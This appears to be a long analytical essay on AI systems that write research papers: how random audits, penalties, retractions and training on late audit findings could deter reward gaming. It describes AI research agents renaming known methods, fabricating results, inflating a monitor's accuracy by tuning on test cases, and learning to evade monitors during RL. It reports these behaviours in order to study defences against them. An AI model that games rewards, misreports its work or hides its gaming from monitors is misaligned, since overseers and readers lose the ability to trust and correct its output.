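If Λ is greater than 1, reviewers can properly verify only a share q = 1/Λ of the claims and have to judge the rest by appearances. If each of the imaginary system's papers counts as one claim, Λ is (1,000 × 6) / 500 = 12, so q is again 8.3%.

Researchers in the model divide their effort between doing sound work and making their work look good. The return on looking good is (1 − q) × γ, where γ measures how much appearances can raise a score that nobody verifies. Once this return at least equals the return on the first bit of sound work, researchers put all their effort into appearances. You et al. warn that a field can reach this point while its decisions still look reliable.

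The model contains no penalty, so verification reduces the return on appearances only in proportion to the verification rate, q. When q is 8.3%, a researcher keeps almost 92% of that return. You et al. add random audits to turn gains that can't survive scrutiny into liabilities, and argue that even a low audit rate would weaken the incentive to game.

A low audit rate can do this only if the penalty is large, but You and colleagues also want the process to be "corrective rather than punitive", with conferences publishing the findings as additions to the paper. An embarrassing addition might badly damage a researcher's reputation, but it would probably harm an AI system's operator much less. If the operator's penalty is 2, with d and f as before, an 8.3% audit rate removes only about 12% of the gain from gaming, and removing all of it would take a rate of 71%. A purely corrective process may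 be worthwhile for making papers accurate, but it is unlikely to deter much gaming unless auditors examine most papers.

If the reward depends on acceptance, auditing only accepted papers lets the same number of audits cover a larger share of the rewarded papers. For example, if the imaginary operator earned nothing until a paper was accepted, and journals accepted 100 a week, 83 audits a week would cover 83% of them. The advantage disappears if the system receives its reward on the day it writes the paper.

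*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes two kinds of random check. Conferences and funders would audit a random sample of accepted papers and funded projects and publish the overall results. They would also commit in advance to having outsiders reproduce or try to disprove a fixed share of the most consequential claims, chosen by lottery, such as those used to justify releasing an AI system. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files so that nobody could fix a paper unnoticed after the draw.

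Navaie argues that the expected cost of faking evidence rises with the chance of selection, which plays the role of a in the deterrence condition. But the proposal doesn't give an audit rate or a penalty, so nobody can calculate whether it would make gaming unprofitable. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

Neither proposal includes trial results. You et al. offer a theoretical argument. Navaie calls the wider code of practice "not a validated intervention" and proposes a trial comparing projects under the new rules with projects under existing ones. Until someone runs such a trial, there is little basis for estimating how much random audits would reduce gaming in research.

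### Limits on the penalty

The penalty for gaming is limited by what the operator has at stake. A researcher with one paper under review can lose that paper and some reputation, which may be worth far less than 17 successful gamed papers. AI can make the problem worse, because having a paper withdrawn matters little to someone who can produce another the same afternoon.

A ban on all of an operator's future papers is a much larger penalty, especially for an operator who submits 1,000 a week. High volume also makes gaming easier to catch. If 50 of those papers are gamed, auditing a random 8.3% of the week's papers has about a 97% chance of catching at least one. But with f at 0.1, auditors would also flag about eight papers a week from an equally prolific operator who gamed none, so a single unconfirmed flag can't justify a ban.

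Wrongly flagged authors bear part of the cost of deterrence. At the break-even audit rate, the average loss on a sound paper is

a × f × L = g × f / (d − f)

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this loss is one seventh of the gain from gaming. The average loss is the same whether the developer audits 29% of papers with a penalty of 5 or 8.3% with a penalty of 17, but the larger penalty falls on fewer papers. If 950 of the 1,000 papers are sound, about 27 sound papers a week lose 5 each under the first policy, and about eight lose 17 each under the second. With the error rates from Luo and colleagues' audits of papers, logs and code, the average loss would be 63% of the gain from gaming. Some honest researchers might reasonably decide not to submit. Those with the most original work could be the first to stop if auditors often mistake unfamiliar work for error.

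Checking each flag before imposing a penalty would greatly reduce the losses on sound papers. Suppose a second reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The detection rate falls slightly, to 0.76, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.01. The break-even audit rate drops from 29% to 27%, and the average loss on a sound paper falls from one seventh of the gain to about one seventy-fifth. If 5% of papers are gamed, about 36 flags a week would need a second review.

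### Who responds to the threat

The condition applies to an operator who knows about the audits, estimates the risk and changes course to avoid the penalty. A company deciding whether to submit papers from a system trained on a novelty reward could do this. It could also make gaming harder to detect. If that lowered d from 0.8 to 0.5, the break-even audit rate would rise from 29% to 50%, so auditors have to keep measuring d after they announce a penalty.

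The penalty also has to come from someone with a reason to impose it. A developer that audits its own system and fines itself loses nothing overall. A journal, customer or regulator can impose a real loss. A large company might be able to do so internally by having a separate team audit the system and holding the team that runs it responsible for the findings.

Announcing a penalty has no effect on a model's training unless the penalty changes the model's rewards. A capable model that read about the audits might take them into account, but it could respond by hiding its gaming better. The 29% is therefore an estimate of what it would take to change an operator's decision. A model may keep gaming at any audit rate unless the operator acts on the auditors' findings.

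## What can be undone when a gamed paper is found late?

Penalising the operator doesn't undo the effects of a paper that other people have already read. If an auditor recognises label smoothing in the "target diffusion" paper after 13 weeks, readers may already have cited it, built on it or added it to a dataset. How much of this can be reversed depends on how the publisher responds to the finding and where the result has been used by then.

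### Correction, expression of concern and retraction

Journals can attach three main kinds of notice to a paper they have already published. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises when to use each one, based on guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journals:

| Notice | When to use it | What it tells readers |
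|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct | The conclusions stand |
| Expression of concern | Serious and credible doubts that the editor can't yet settle, perhaps because the data no longer exist | Be cautious for now |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings, misrepresentation or misconduct such as plagiarism | Don't rely on this paper |

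A retracted paper normally stays online with a label, so a retraction is a warning rather than a deletion.

The journal's editor decides which notice to publish, while the author's university or employer usually decides whether anyone committed misconduct. COPE tells editors not to wait for the institution's verdict if they already know a paper is unreliable.

These criteria suit false results better than false claims of novelty. The memory gate paper would probably qualify for retraction because its main conclusion depended on unequal training. The "target diffusion" paper is harder to classify. Its results are correct, so an editor might add the missing citation as a correction. But a correction is supposed to leave the conclusions intact, and the paper's main conclusion was that the method is new. An editor who considered the renaming plagiarism could retract the paper instead. COPE also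 lists undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction, which could be enough if the operator had hidden that AI generated the paper.

A developer that publishes in its own repository has no outside editor, so it can make corrections very quickly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts within a day. But this also means that the organisation deciding whether to withdraw a paper is the one that the withdrawal would embarrass.

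### Months, years or decades

COPE asks editors to retract as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, but sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed to reach a decision varies too much to set one (*New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). If an investigation is likely to take several months, COPE recommends an expression of concern in the meantime. Andrew Grey, who has identified many flawed papers, thinks a notice should follow within a few weeks of the decision to retract, and says it can currently take many months.

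*Preventing fraud in biomedical research* reports that 459 cardiovascular papers published between 1975 and 2020 were retracted an average of 1.4 years after publication. The delay tended to shorten over time. These figures cover only one field. The average also leaves out flawed papers that journals hadn't yet retracted, so it probably understates how long a flawed paper remains unmarked.

Some delays are far longer. In November 2026, *The Lancet* retracted a case report about an infant's death from opioid poisoning (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). The report, on codeine and breastfeeding, was about 20 years old, according to the title of Retraction Watch's *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report*. If it changed doctors' advice to mothers, the retraction came too late for most of those mothers.

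### 2,810 papers with invented references

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of references by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. They examined about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the remaining suspect references. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they counted it as an ordinary error.

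They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that they could verify. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The fabrication rate rose more than twelvefold, from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. (This rate seems to count references rather than papers, since some papers contain several.)

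The software's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references are false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the team skipped references without PubMed identifiers and didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed, so the real total could be much higher. The audit also can't show whether the cause was careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or something else.

Publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, or about 45. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that none of the retractions was for fabricated references and none of the corrections fixed such references. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that action is very rare.

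Topaz and his colleagues got the 1.6% figure by checking for publisher action in February, three months before the audit came out, when many publishers may not have known about the references. The figure is good evidence that publishers rarely find and fix this fault themselves, but it doesn't show how they respond to a warning.

Even when publishers know about a fabricated reference, they disagree about what to do. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, call for retraction in every case because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks it depends on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees with Resnik and would retract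 a paper if the fabricated references were central to its conclusions. He cites one paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated. But 91% of the flagged papers had only one or two, and he thinks a correction is often enough for those.

Resnik and Topaz's approach is fairer to authors who made a minor mistake, but it requires someone to read each paper. If one editor read one paper each working day, the 2,810 papers would take more than ten years.

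Rules for unpublished manuscripts are clearer. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor at *The Lancet*, said the journal rejects manuscripts with inappropriate invented references even if it initially accepted them. She also said publishers still need to agree on how to handle such cases.

Some publishers do retract papers. In November 2026, one retracted an editorial by the editors of an education journal because of problems with its references. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, at least nine of the 31 references cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

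### When the fault is already public

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on what happens after detection, because it covers faults that people had already reported. The paper concerns fraud by humans, particularly *paper mills*, businesses that sell mass-produced papers of low quality or with fabricated results.

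The team used comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, to find 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers. They argue that such duplication means the studies can't have happened as described. When the team collected its retraction records in March 2024, journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, even though about nine in ten dated from 2020 or earlier.

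The team also combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products into one list of 32,786 papers. Of the 29,956 they found in OpenAlex, an open index of research, journals had retracted 8,589, or 28.7%. The share was almost the same for an older list that the image specialist Elisabeth Bik and others compiled. Journals had retracted 370 of the more than 1,300 papers on that list by March 2021, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*.

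Suspected paper-mill output doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all publications doubled every 15 years. If these rates continued for five years, suspected output would grow about tenfold and retractions less than threefold. Richardson and colleagues estimate that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected paper-mill products.

These growth rates are uncertain. Richardson and colleagues could count only reported fraud, and they acknowledge that more people looking for it could create a false trend. Some of the suspected papers may also be sound. Retractions also grow unevenly, partly because journals often issue them in large batches. *Can I trust this paper?* reports over 4,000 retractions in 2022, over 10,000 in 2023 and about 5,000 in 2024.

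Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that retractions had increased mostly because journals had become more willing to retract bad papers. His evidence was that more journals were issuing retractions, but each was issuing no more than before. This is compatible with Richardson and colleagues' results, because editors can become more willing to retract while the number of bad papers grows even faster.

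The growth rates don't show how quickly gamed AI research will spread, because paper mills depend on paying customers and sometimes on cooperative editors, and an AI developer needs neither. In the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors whom the team flagged had handled 1.3% of all papers but 30.2% of the retracted ones.

The gap between a finding and a retraction is more relevant to AI research. Earlier, with an audit rate of 8.3% and a detection rate of 0.3, auditors caught about 2.5% of gamed papers. If publishers then retracted 28.7% of those, the share of gamed papers retracted would be

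0.083 × 0.3 × 0.287 ≈ 0.7%

Better detection would raise this figure, but a publisher could also raise it by acting on every confirmed finding. It would then retract three and a half times as many gamed papers with the same audits.

### Where a gamed result can go

Suppose the imaginary system writes a medical paper about software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tests the software with data from 12 hospitals but reports only the one where the warnings worked. Two years later, an auditor finds the results from the other 11 hospitals.

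By the time a gamed paper is found, other researchers have cited it. Those who mention it only in an introduction can add a note. Others used its accuracy figure to decide how many patients to enrol in a trial. If the figure was too high, the trial may be too small to answer the research question, and they would have to recruit more patients or start again.

A review article may also have combined the paper with other studies in a *meta-analysis*, a calculation that pools their results. For example, if four sound studies each find a benefit of 2 percentage points and the gamed paper reports 12, the simple average is

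(2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 12) / 5 = 4

The gamed paper's 12 doubled the apparent benefit from 2 to 4. This is easy to undo, because anyone can remove the 12 and recalculate the average. COPE lists reliance on corrected or retracted work as a reason to retract a review. But somebody has to notice that the review relies on the gamed paper, and reviews often have other problems too. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in 79 systematic reviews, and the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

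Clinical guidelines often rely on such reviews. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated studies can pass through meta-analyses into recommendations that affect patients. Once the sepsis paper is found to be gamed, a committee can change its guideline and hospitals can switch the software off, but neither step helps a patient who was treated late because a doctor trusted a warning system that gave no alert.

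A funder can stop paying for a follow-up project and perhaps reclaim the unspent money. But it can't easily compensate the applicant who lost the competition and moved to another field, and the researchers can't get back the two years they spent on the project.

The paper may also have reached other AI systems. Richardson and colleagues warn that language models can't yet distinguish sound science from fraudulent science. In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Richardson adds that nobody knows which unsound papers will end up in the training data of the models that write later papers.

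Whether an AI developer can undo a gamed paper's influence on a system depends on how the system used the paper. If the system looked it up in a database while writing, the developer can delete or label the entry, and later searches will reflect the change. If the paper was in the training data, its influence is spread across the model's parameters. The developer can leave the paper out of the next training set, but there is no simple way to remove its influence from an existing model. Papers that the model wrote in the meantime may also repeat the gamed paper's claim without citing it.

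### What nobody can take back

A retraction can stop people from relying on a result, but it can't undo what they have already done with it or make them forget it. This matters most for research that is dangerous to publish and research that people use to judge whether an AI system is safe.

Suppose a biology paper exaggerates how new its method is and contains working instructions for making a virus spread more easily. An auditor can correct the novelty claim months later, but by then the instructions are already on other people's computers, and a retraction might draw more attention to them. Audits after publication are especially unhelpful here because a successful reproduction would confirm that the instructions work. Someone has to look for this kind of danger before the paper comes out.

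Suppose a safety paper reports that a monitoring program catches 99% of attempts by an AI agent to leak private data. The true figure is 60%, but the system that wrote the paper inflated the result by tuning the program on the test cases. A developer relies on the paper when it releases an agent to customers. The agent then tries to leak data 1,000 times, and 400 attempts succeed instead of the 10 or so the developer expected.

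After an audit exposes the error, the developer can shut the agent down if it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't recover the leaked data. If the developer had also released the model's parameters, it couldn't shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Neither situation is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because a few decisions can do serious harm before the feedback arrives. The developer would need to check the 99% claim before the release, no matter how reliable its later audits were.

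### Tracing the work that depends on a result

Defenders of late audits can reply that a permanent record still limits the damage. If a doctor's bad advice came from a guideline that cited a review that cited the sepsis paper, investigators can follow the references and re-examine each step, which may be impossible if the doctor gave the advice from memory.

Investigators can also use records to trace one bad paper to others. Richardson and colleagues collected shared images that linked 2,213 papers into 20 groups, so an investigator who finds one suspicious paper has a reason to look at the rest of its group. This is even easier when one AI system wrote all the papers. An auditor who recognises label smoothing under a new name can search the system's next 13,000 papers for the same trick, including those that nobody has read.

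This tracing is slow with reference lists alone, because they don't distinguish papers that rely on a result from papers that only mention it. Suppose 200 papers cite the sepsis paper but only ten use its accuracy figure. At six hours each, auditing all 200 takes 1,200 hours, while auditing the ten takes 60. Reference lists also omit people who used the code without citing the paper, and models trained on the paper.

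A more useful dependency record would include:

- a permanent identifier for each version of a paper, its code and its data;
- the purpose of each citation, such as background, method or evidence for a particular claim;
- the papers in each AI system's training data and search database, and any later models trained on that system's output;
- the results behind each clinical guideline, funding decision or safety approval, with someone to contact if one of them fails.

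Software can already check whether a journal has retracted a cited work by using the Retraction Watch database, which anyone can obtain through Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for papers. Ma's blueprints could record which claims depend on which evidence. Topaz and his colleagues want indexes to attach warnings to a paper's record, so that the warnings appear with any reference to it. This would help with papers that have known faults but no retraction, which make up most of Richardson and colleagues' suspected cases. The warnings would have to distinguish suspected faults from confirmed ones, because a false warning would spread just as widely.

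Warnings can also get lost if they depend on one person telling the next. Suppose the journal has to alert the review's authors, who alert the guideline committee, which alerts hospitals. If each step works 80% of the time, a hospital hears about the problem with probability

0.8³ ≈ 51%

If each step works only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 3%. An index that recorded the whole chain could alert the hospital directly, without waiting for the review's authors and the committee to pass the warning on.

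## Can late audit findings be used to train the system?

By the time an auditor recognises label smoothing in the "target diffusion" paper, training on the judge's score of 7 has already changed the model's parameters. Retracting the paper warns readers but doesn't reverse those changes. Reversing them exactly requires restoring a copy of the model saved before the reward and repeating the training with a corrected score, which discards 13 weeks of learning. A developer who wants to keep the current model has to use the finding to change its future behaviour.

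The finding also concerns an older version of the model. If the developer updates the parameters four times a day, the current model is 364 versions newer after 13 weeks. Reinforcement learning works best on text that the current model wrote. Older text is *off-policy*, and training on it gets harder and less efficient as the delay grows, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026).

Short delays do little harm. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system that used answers up to three updates old with almost no loss of quality, but in the imaginary system three updates take less than a day. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) summarises methods that keep older text useful by limiting how much it can change the model. These limits are a problem for audits, because a developer who finally catches a gamed paper wants the finding to change the model a lot.

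Developers also face the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which of the system's choices led to the reward. A research run can have hundreds of steps. If the developer lowers the reward for the whole "target diffusion" run, the update discourages the sound code and the honest experiment along with the renaming. An audit that identifies the faulty step makes credit assignment easier. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge weight each step of a run by its contribution and used the weights to scale the update.

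A developer can feed a finding into training in at least three ways:

| Route | Data needed | Delay | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the old reward | The stored run, the rewards of the papers it competed with, and the verdict | The audit, then the next update | Most gamed papers never get an audit |
| Retrain the judge | Many audited papers, both gamed and sound | The audits and the retraining, then none for new papers | The judge learns superficial features of a few examples |
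| Write a test | One confirmed fault and a program or task that exposes it | The audit and the writing, then none for new papers | The system passes the test and games the reward another way |

### Revising the old reward

The developer first saves each run in full, including the probability the model gave each piece of text. When an audit finding arrives, the developer subtracts a penalty from the stored reward and compares the paper with its original group again. The corrected run then goes into the next training update, with an adjustment for its age.

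Researchers who train simulated robots have for years revised old rewards. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes four algorithms that rescore all their stored experience whenever the reward model changes. In a simulated walking task, performance was worse when some of the experience kept its original, incorrect scores.

Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, proposes something similar for language models. The training program queues each late score and adds a limited correction to the next update. In a simulated problem small enough to solve exactly, this reduced the bias in what the system learned by a factor of up to 47.9. But the scores arrived only a few updates late, and the test didn't involve a language model. Raj also proves that the bias disappears only if the full late score eventually reaches training, and with audits,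 most papers never get a late score.

Suppose auditors examine 1% of the papers, or ten a week, with a detection rate of 0.8, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 5. By the deterrence condition, the extra penalty that a gamed paper can expect, compared with a sound one, is

0.01 × (0.8 − 0.1) × 5 = 0.035

The gain from gaming is 1, so training would still push strongly towards it. To cancel the gain, L would have to be

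1 / (0.01 × 0.7) ≈ 143

Each audited paper has to stand in for 100 papers, and the remaining factor of 1.43 makes up for the auditors' mistakes. The threat alone might deter a company, but it doesn't affect training, and 99% of gamed papers keep their rewards.

A penalty of 143 would also make training very noisy. If 100 of the 1,000 weekly papers are gamed, ten random audits cover one gamed paper and nine sound ones on average. The auditors flag an average of 0.8 gamed papers and 0.9 sound papers a week, so more than half of the penalties fall on sound papers. Gamed papers still do worse on average, but with only about seven flags a month, chance could easily outweigh that difference for a long time.

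Common versions of GRPO can't deliver such a penalty, because they divide each paper's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier group, with rewards of 4, 5, 4 and 7, the paper that earned 7 gets a training score of +1.63. If an auditor flags it and the penalty is 5, its reward falls to 2 and its training score to −1.61. If the penalty is 143, its reward falls to −136, but its training score falls only to −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. A developer could remove the division or repeat the corrected run many times, but then one finding about an old paper could dominate an update.

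The developer would probably do better to use the finding to search for the same fault in this week's papers. If the search finds 30 more methods under false names, the developer can lower the rewards for those papers before the next update. This corrects recent text, including papers that no auditor has opened, but it requires a judge or a program that can recognise the fault.

### Retraining the judge

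A developer can collect audited papers, train the judge to predict the auditors' verdicts, and use the improved judge to score new papers on the day they appear. This helps because the judge scores every paper. With L = 5, it only has to flag gamed papers 20 percentage points more often than sound ones to cancel a gain of 1. A mediocre judge that flags 35% of gamed papers and 10% of sound ones would impose an average extra penalty of 1.25, compared with 0.035 from much better auditors who check 1% of papers.

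But the judge can do this only if it recognises gaming in papers that nobody has audited, and it has few examples to learn from. Ten audits a week provide 520 labels a year. If a tenth of the papers are gamed, only about 52 of those 520 would be gamed. The auditors would flag about 42 of the gamed papers, along with about 47 sound ones. Unless someone confirms each flag, slightly more than half of the papers labelled as gamed would be sound.

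Even if the labels are correct, the judge can learn the wrong pattern from them. Suppose three of the gamed papers rename known methods, and all three take their new terms from physics. The judge could learn to treat physics terms as a sign of gaming. It would then penalise sound work inspired by physics and miss a method renamed with terms from economics.

Good labels are scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained its software on 402 replication outcomes from several large projects in the social and behavioural sciences, and kept 30 more for testing. Citation counts are far easier to collect. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model on 34,973 papers to predict which of five citation bands a paper belonged to, and the model was right 48% of the time. A developer running 520 audits a year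 would need 67 years to collect as many labels.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 720,341 pairs of papers to train a judge to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain took several times as many examples. If the same is true of audit labels, the first few hundred could be quite useful, but progress after that would be slow.

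### Turning a fault into a test

A developer can write a test from a single audit finding. After the audit of the memory gate paper, for example, a developer could write a program that reads the settings of both versions compared in a paper and fails the paper if they were trained for different lengths of time. The program could then check every later paper before the judge scores it.

Researchers already build tests from faults that others found in finished work. Audits and log analyses had shown that some research agents invent data when an experiment fails and report results as if it had succeeded. In response, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) introduced tasks that measure how often agents fabricate or misrepresent results under pressure to finish. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions SENTINEL, a system that generates new training tasks from an agent's observed failures. Developers can also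 use audit findings to repair scoring programs. Naboulsi cites an audit in which Zhong and colleagues found that 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks were exploitable, and so strengthened the programs that check the answers.

Research agents still fail many such tests. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity checks. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. Training one of those six with a single pass-or-fail reward would probably teach it very little, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group and every paper would score zero. Giving partial credit for each check would help.

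None of the 135 submissions, including the 21 that passed the integrity checks, met the standard that a scientist in the field had set. Tests can therefore remove known faults without making the research good.

These tests are also harder to write for novelty than for training lengths. A test for label smoothing under another name won't catch weight decay under another name. The developer could broaden the test by disguising hundreds of published methods, as Gupta and Pruthi did with 480 papers, and checking whether the judge identifies them. The test would still cover only the kinds of disguise the developer had thought of.

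### What happens when feedback waits for the outcome

There is good evidence from tasks other than research that later feedback can teach a model better behaviour. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In ordinary training, an LLM acting as the customer rated each conversation as soon as it ended. In *hindsight simulation*, the rating came only after a model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution.

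The team then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and 1 if they buy the cheapest suitable product. The first row is the most worrying for novelty rewards, because people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Similarly, a judge that scores a paper on the day it appears does so before any later audit findings are available.

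But nobody in this experiment had to wait for a real outcome during training, because a list of product features was enough to check whether a television in the shop had the right resolution. There is no comparable list for checking whether a new method will work on other data. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. A simulator that predicts an audit result by reading the paper would lose much of this protection, because the system could influence the prediction by writing a more persuasive paper.

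Experiments that train on citations avoid the wait by using old papers. Tong and colleagues used their citation judge as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. Three LLMs rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. With a judge not trained on citations as the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the gain over 50% didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

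Kale and colleagues used computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and citation counts from March 2026. A majority of LLM evaluators judged 51.7% of the trained model's ideas to have high potential impact compared with a real paper's idea, up from 30.7% before training. The trained model's ideas were more specific, which may partly explain the scores. One of them, a design for detecting fake faces, included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had run an experiment. The evaluators still judged it impactful. This looks a lot like the gaming that audits are supposed to catch, though a single example can't show how often it happens.

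Past review outcomes can also serve as training labels. *AlphaResearch* (2025) trained a model to predict average review scores from the abstracts of 2017–2024 ICLR submissions, then used it to filter new ideas. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) lists a 2025 system that combines reinforcement learning with a loop in which two agents produce, review and refine research. These methods are convenient, but a score based on an abstract can't reflect a fault in the code.

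Falck and colleagues come closest to training on inspections of research artifacts. They trained their system, Faraday, on 242 tasks, giving it an hour on each to reproduce a hidden figure from a published machine learning paper. An AI judge then had ten minutes to examine the files and the full record of the run, and could rerun the code. One of its five criteria was scientific integrity. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of test tasks from other sciences. It was also less likely to hard-code the expected result in the examples the team examined by hand, but these came from tasks chosen because Faraday did unusually well on them.

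This suggests that inspection can work as a reward. But Faraday was replicating other people's papers, so the judge had the original figure to compare with, and its verdict arrived within minutes. No published experiment appears to have trained a research system on late audits of its own papers, so we can only guess from related work whether any of the three routes would reduce gaming.

### Training away the signs of gaming

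The main objection to all three routes is that training can remove the signs an auditor notices without stopping the gaming. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model when a monitor flagged reward hacking in its written reasoning could make the reasoning less revealing without ending the hacking.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged an answer. The monitor was either an LLM judge or a program that reads the model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating, even though the monitors had been accurate before training.

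Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as the real monitors, including those that had started out equally or more accurate. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, unlike real auditors' mistakes, such as failing to connect "target diffusion" with label smoothing. Choosing papers at random doesn't help, because the same auditor will miss the same faults in whichever papers come up.

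Switching to another AI judge may not restore the lost accuracy either. The judge used in training became 43% less accurate on the runs examined, and three other judges not used in training became 30–34% less accurate. A developer who checked the results with one of those three would still have mistaken much of the cheating for honest work.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. In one of the harshest settings, with penalties weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer, the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs. A penalty of 143 times the gain from gaming is far larger than any tested in this experiment.

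Some results are more encouraging. More capable judges kept more of their accuracy. In another task, which involved writing biographies, a better judge that flagged answers more readily cut the rate of invented facts to about what it had been before training. But the study used one small model, and the researchers knew what kind of cheating to look for, which a developer using a novelty reward often won't know.

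### Audits that a better-written paper can't satisfy

The objection is weaker when passing an audit depends on facts about the world. A reader's impression depends on the writing, which the system controls completely. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), when automated reviewers in one study saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also considered the research artifacts showed that these scores were too high.

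Testing on new data is a stronger check than reading the existing files. In the earlier example, a memory gate that did nothing had a 46% chance of showing a large gain on at least one of 12 datasets. If the auditor chooses a new dataset after the system submits the paper, that chance falls to 5%, regardless of how many datasets the system tried or how well it wrote the paper. With three new datasets, the chance of a large gain on all three is about one in 8,000. The system can improve those odds honestly by finding a component that works.

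An independent replication has a similar advantage because the system doesn't write the second program or its logs. Both checks take a lot of resources, so they produce few labels. A developer who wants to influence the papers that nobody replicates would have to combine these checks with one of the three routes.

Training on replication results alone would also reward renaming old methods over trying new ideas. Suppose 95% of renamed methods pass a replication, because the methods were already sound, and only 50% of really new ideas do. A system that earns 1 for each pass would average 0.95 by renaming and 0.5 by trying something new, so training would make papers like "target diffusion" more common.

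To remove this advantage, the developer would have to search for prior art as well and give no reward to a paper that fails the search. If the search never flags an original paper, renaming stops paying when

0.95 × (1 − d) < 0.5

or when the search catches more than about 47% of renamed methods. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, two models with a search tool caught 51% and 69% of disguised papers, so the condition might hold at the start of training. But the search's verdict would then be part of the reward, and its detection rate could fall as the system learned which disguises it misses.

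## Should audit findings only decide what is published and deployed?

A search for prior art is more likely to keep its detection rate if its verdicts never affect the reward. A developer could use the verdicts only to decide which papers to publish or which systems to deploy, a rule known as a *deployment filter*. An audit whose findings never enter training is called a *held-out audit*, and it therefore remains an independent measurement of gaming.

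### Papers, scores and whole systems

The narrowest filter blocks individual papers. STAI-X kept papers with unresolved issues out of its proceedings, but authors could repair their code and try again, so the rule improved papers instead of discarding them. This kind of filter works only if papers are audited before publication. If audits take 13 weeks, the hypothetical system will have 13,000 papers in the queue.

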